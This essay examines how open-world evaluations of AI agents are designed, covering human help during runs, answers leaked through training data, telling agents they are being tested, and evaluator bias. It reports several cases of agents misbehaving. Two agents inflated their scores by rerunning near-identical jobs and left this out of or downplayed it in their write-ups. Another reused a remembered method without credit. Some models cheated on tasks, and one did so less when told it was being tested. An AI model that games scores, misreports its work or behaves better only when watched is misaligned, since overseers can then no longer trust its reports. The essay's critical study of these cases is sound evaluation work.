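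*LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested newer agents, based on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, on long programming tasks. Some agents received a plan at the start, while others could ask a person for help at any point, up to three times. The person refused any request for code. Help on request generally worked better than a plan alone, possibly because a person who answers during the task can respond to problems that nobody foresaw.

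The quality of the help matters too. *From Tasks to Turns* (2026) compared simulated guidance in the styles of an expert and an ordinary user. The expert style more often supplied new information and corrections, while the ordinary style was more repetitive. On command-line tasks, the quality of the work was 81% with expert-style guidance and 71% with the ordinary style. On another set of tasks, both reached 100%. In an open-world evaluation, the helper is often an expert who designed the test, so the result may be better than an ordinary user could achieve with the same agent and the same number of messages.

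Evaluators could test whether help makes a difference on one task with as few as six runs. They would choose three at random to receive help under written rules and give the other three none. Suppose all three assisted runs succeed and the others fail. If help made no difference, the three successes would all fall in the assisted runs only one time in 20. Six app tests would cost about $6,000, but the result would apply only to that task and kind of help.

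### When the agent may already know the answer

An agent also has help, even if nobody intervenes, when it has learned the solution in training. Epoch AI ran into this problem with InnovationEval, which asks an agent to invent a post-training method (a way to improve a language model after its main training). Owen reported early results in October 2026. Epoch AI compared the agents' methods with one from a recent human paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

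GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over an existing method, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

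InnovationEval measures research ability with a numerical score, whereas the second CRUX test relied on the judgement of the original authors. Both gave a negative result, which makes it less likely that the CRUX agents failed only because those authors preferred their own approaches.

While Epoch AI was finishing its work, developers released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO, but did not credit the paper. It had even searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Owen attributes most of its result to memory, though the scores alone would have suggested that the newer model was better at inventing methods.

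Like human help, prior knowledge weakens the evidence from a model's successes but not from its failures. GPT-6 Astra's higher score is therefore weak evidence of its ability to invent. But none of the models matched SDPO even when they remembered the method, and Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. These failures are good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

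A research question therefore stops being a useful test once its answer enters the training data of new models. Epoch AI could use a published paper because it blocked internet access and had models that predated the paper. CRUX gave its agents web access, so it needed questions whose answers were still unpublished.

Changes to websites and platform rules cause a similar problem when evaluators repeat a live test. Evaluators can check the log to see which pages an agent opened, but not what it remembered from training. They can also run the old agent again alongside the new one, if its model is still available. If the old agent used to fail but now succeeds repeatedly, the task has probably become easier.

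### Telling the agent that it is in a test

CRUX told its agents in both tests that they were being evaluated. Kapoor and colleagues argue that capable models increasingly recognise tests anyway, and that future agents may come across CRUX's published work. Telling the agent also lets evaluators explain which kinds of help it can request freely. They add that evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of whether a model behaves well, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, even if it recognised the test.

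The argument works for successes, but failures are harder to interpret. An agent that recognises a test might deliberately hold back, or follow its instructions more cautiously than it would for an ordinary user. A success also does not show that the agent would work the same way outside a test.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a small experiment on this point. The blogger used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

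peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison used only one artificial task. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws, so its restraint in an obvious test may not carry over to more realistic work. Evaluators who tell an agent about a test can report what it was able to do, but they should not treat its good conduct as typical. This applies to the second CRUX test, in which the main agents caught five false reports by their subagents and kept them out of the final papers. Kirgis and colleagues list evaluation awareness among the study's limitations for this reason.

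Evaluators could estimate the disclosure's effect in a dry run by repeating a short part of the task with and without it. If the agent behaves the same way in both cases, the disclosure probably matters little. But the agent may also have recognised the test without being told, so evaluators should check its reasoning for signs of this.

### Evaluators' choices and beliefs

Evaluators' decisions can greatly change a result, even on a benchmark. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them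 out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

METR could calculate the result under each rule, but in an open-world evaluation, researchers make many choices before the run and can't easily go back and try the alternatives. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had leeway in choosing the questions, designing the study and carrying it out. Because some of them doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, they might have stopped improving the scaffold too early. A company that tests its own model has the opposite incentive. Kapoor and colleagues note that reports of open-world evaluations often come only from the people who ran them.

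In the second CRUX test, Stephan Rabanser belonged to the five-person core team, was an author of the human TabPFN paper and reviewed papers that the agents had written. The team that revised the agents' instructions therefore included someone who knew the human answer to one of the questions. The team's rule against guidance specific to either question reduces the risk that some of this knowledge leaked into the instructions, but outsiders can't fully check whether any did because the detailed TabPFN logs are not public. A leak is unlikely to have mattered here, since the scores were low, but it could matter a great deal if an agent succeeded.

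The team included co-authors with different views and reported their disagreements. This helps readers judge the interpretation, but the core team still made the main design decisions.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* proposes bringing in "adversarial collaborators", researchers who expect a different result and help run the study. Those who expect agents to succeed have reason to look for a better scaffold, while sceptics have reason to count every hint given to the agent. Before the main run, the two sides should agree on what help to allow, how many attempts to make and which results would change their minds. Neither side could then easily blame the design for an unwelcome result.

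### Six recommendations and the gaps they leave

Kapoor and colleagues offer six preliminary recommendations for open-world evaluations. Each deals with a real threat to validity but leaves part of the problem unsolved:

| Recommendation | Threat it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| State which ability the test measures and what a success would imply | People judge the result by the wrong standard, as in the dispute over the C compiler | The task may still be a poor test of that ability |
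| Record when, why and how people intervene | The agent gets credit for human work | Evaluators can still decide during the run how much to help |
| Analyse the logs and publish them | Shortcuts stay hidden, and outsiders can't check the interpretation | Analysts may miss things, and the run is still hard to repeat |
| Monitor the agent in real time | Harm or invented information goes unnoticed until later | The monitor can make mistakes too |
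| Hold dry runs first | Faults in the setup spoil the main run | Evaluators may tune the setup to the task or leave out failed attempts |
| Report the cost | Readers can't tell whether a larger budget would change the result | Model fees leave out the working time of the people who helped |

None of the six recommendations requires evaluators to report every attempt. A team could follow all of them for one successful run and never mention nine earlier failures. The recommendations also don't specify who should judge the result. Independent graders would be a useful safeguard when evaluators have a stake in the outcome.

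Another gap is that evaluators don't have to decide in advance what help to allow. In the app test, the agent was allowed in advance to hand over CAPTCHAs, but the team still had to make a judgement call about OpenClaw's crash. Evaluators can give or withhold a hint depending on whether they hope for success or expect failure, and so influence the result even if they document their decisions accurately.

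*LongCLI-Bench* allowed at most three interventions and no code. Rules for an open-world evaluation could also list the obstacles that people may clear and specify what a helper may write to the agent. Someone with no stake in the result could decide cases that the rules don't cover. The best time to write these rules is between the dry runs and the main run, when the evaluators know which obstacles to expect but not yet whether the agent will need help to succeed.

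If evaluators change a rule during the main run, they should report the outcome under both the old rule and the new one. In the second CRUX test, the evaluators could have asked the original authors to grade the five-day drafts as well as the final papers. Comparing the grades would have shown whether the extra day and the requested rewrite made a difference.
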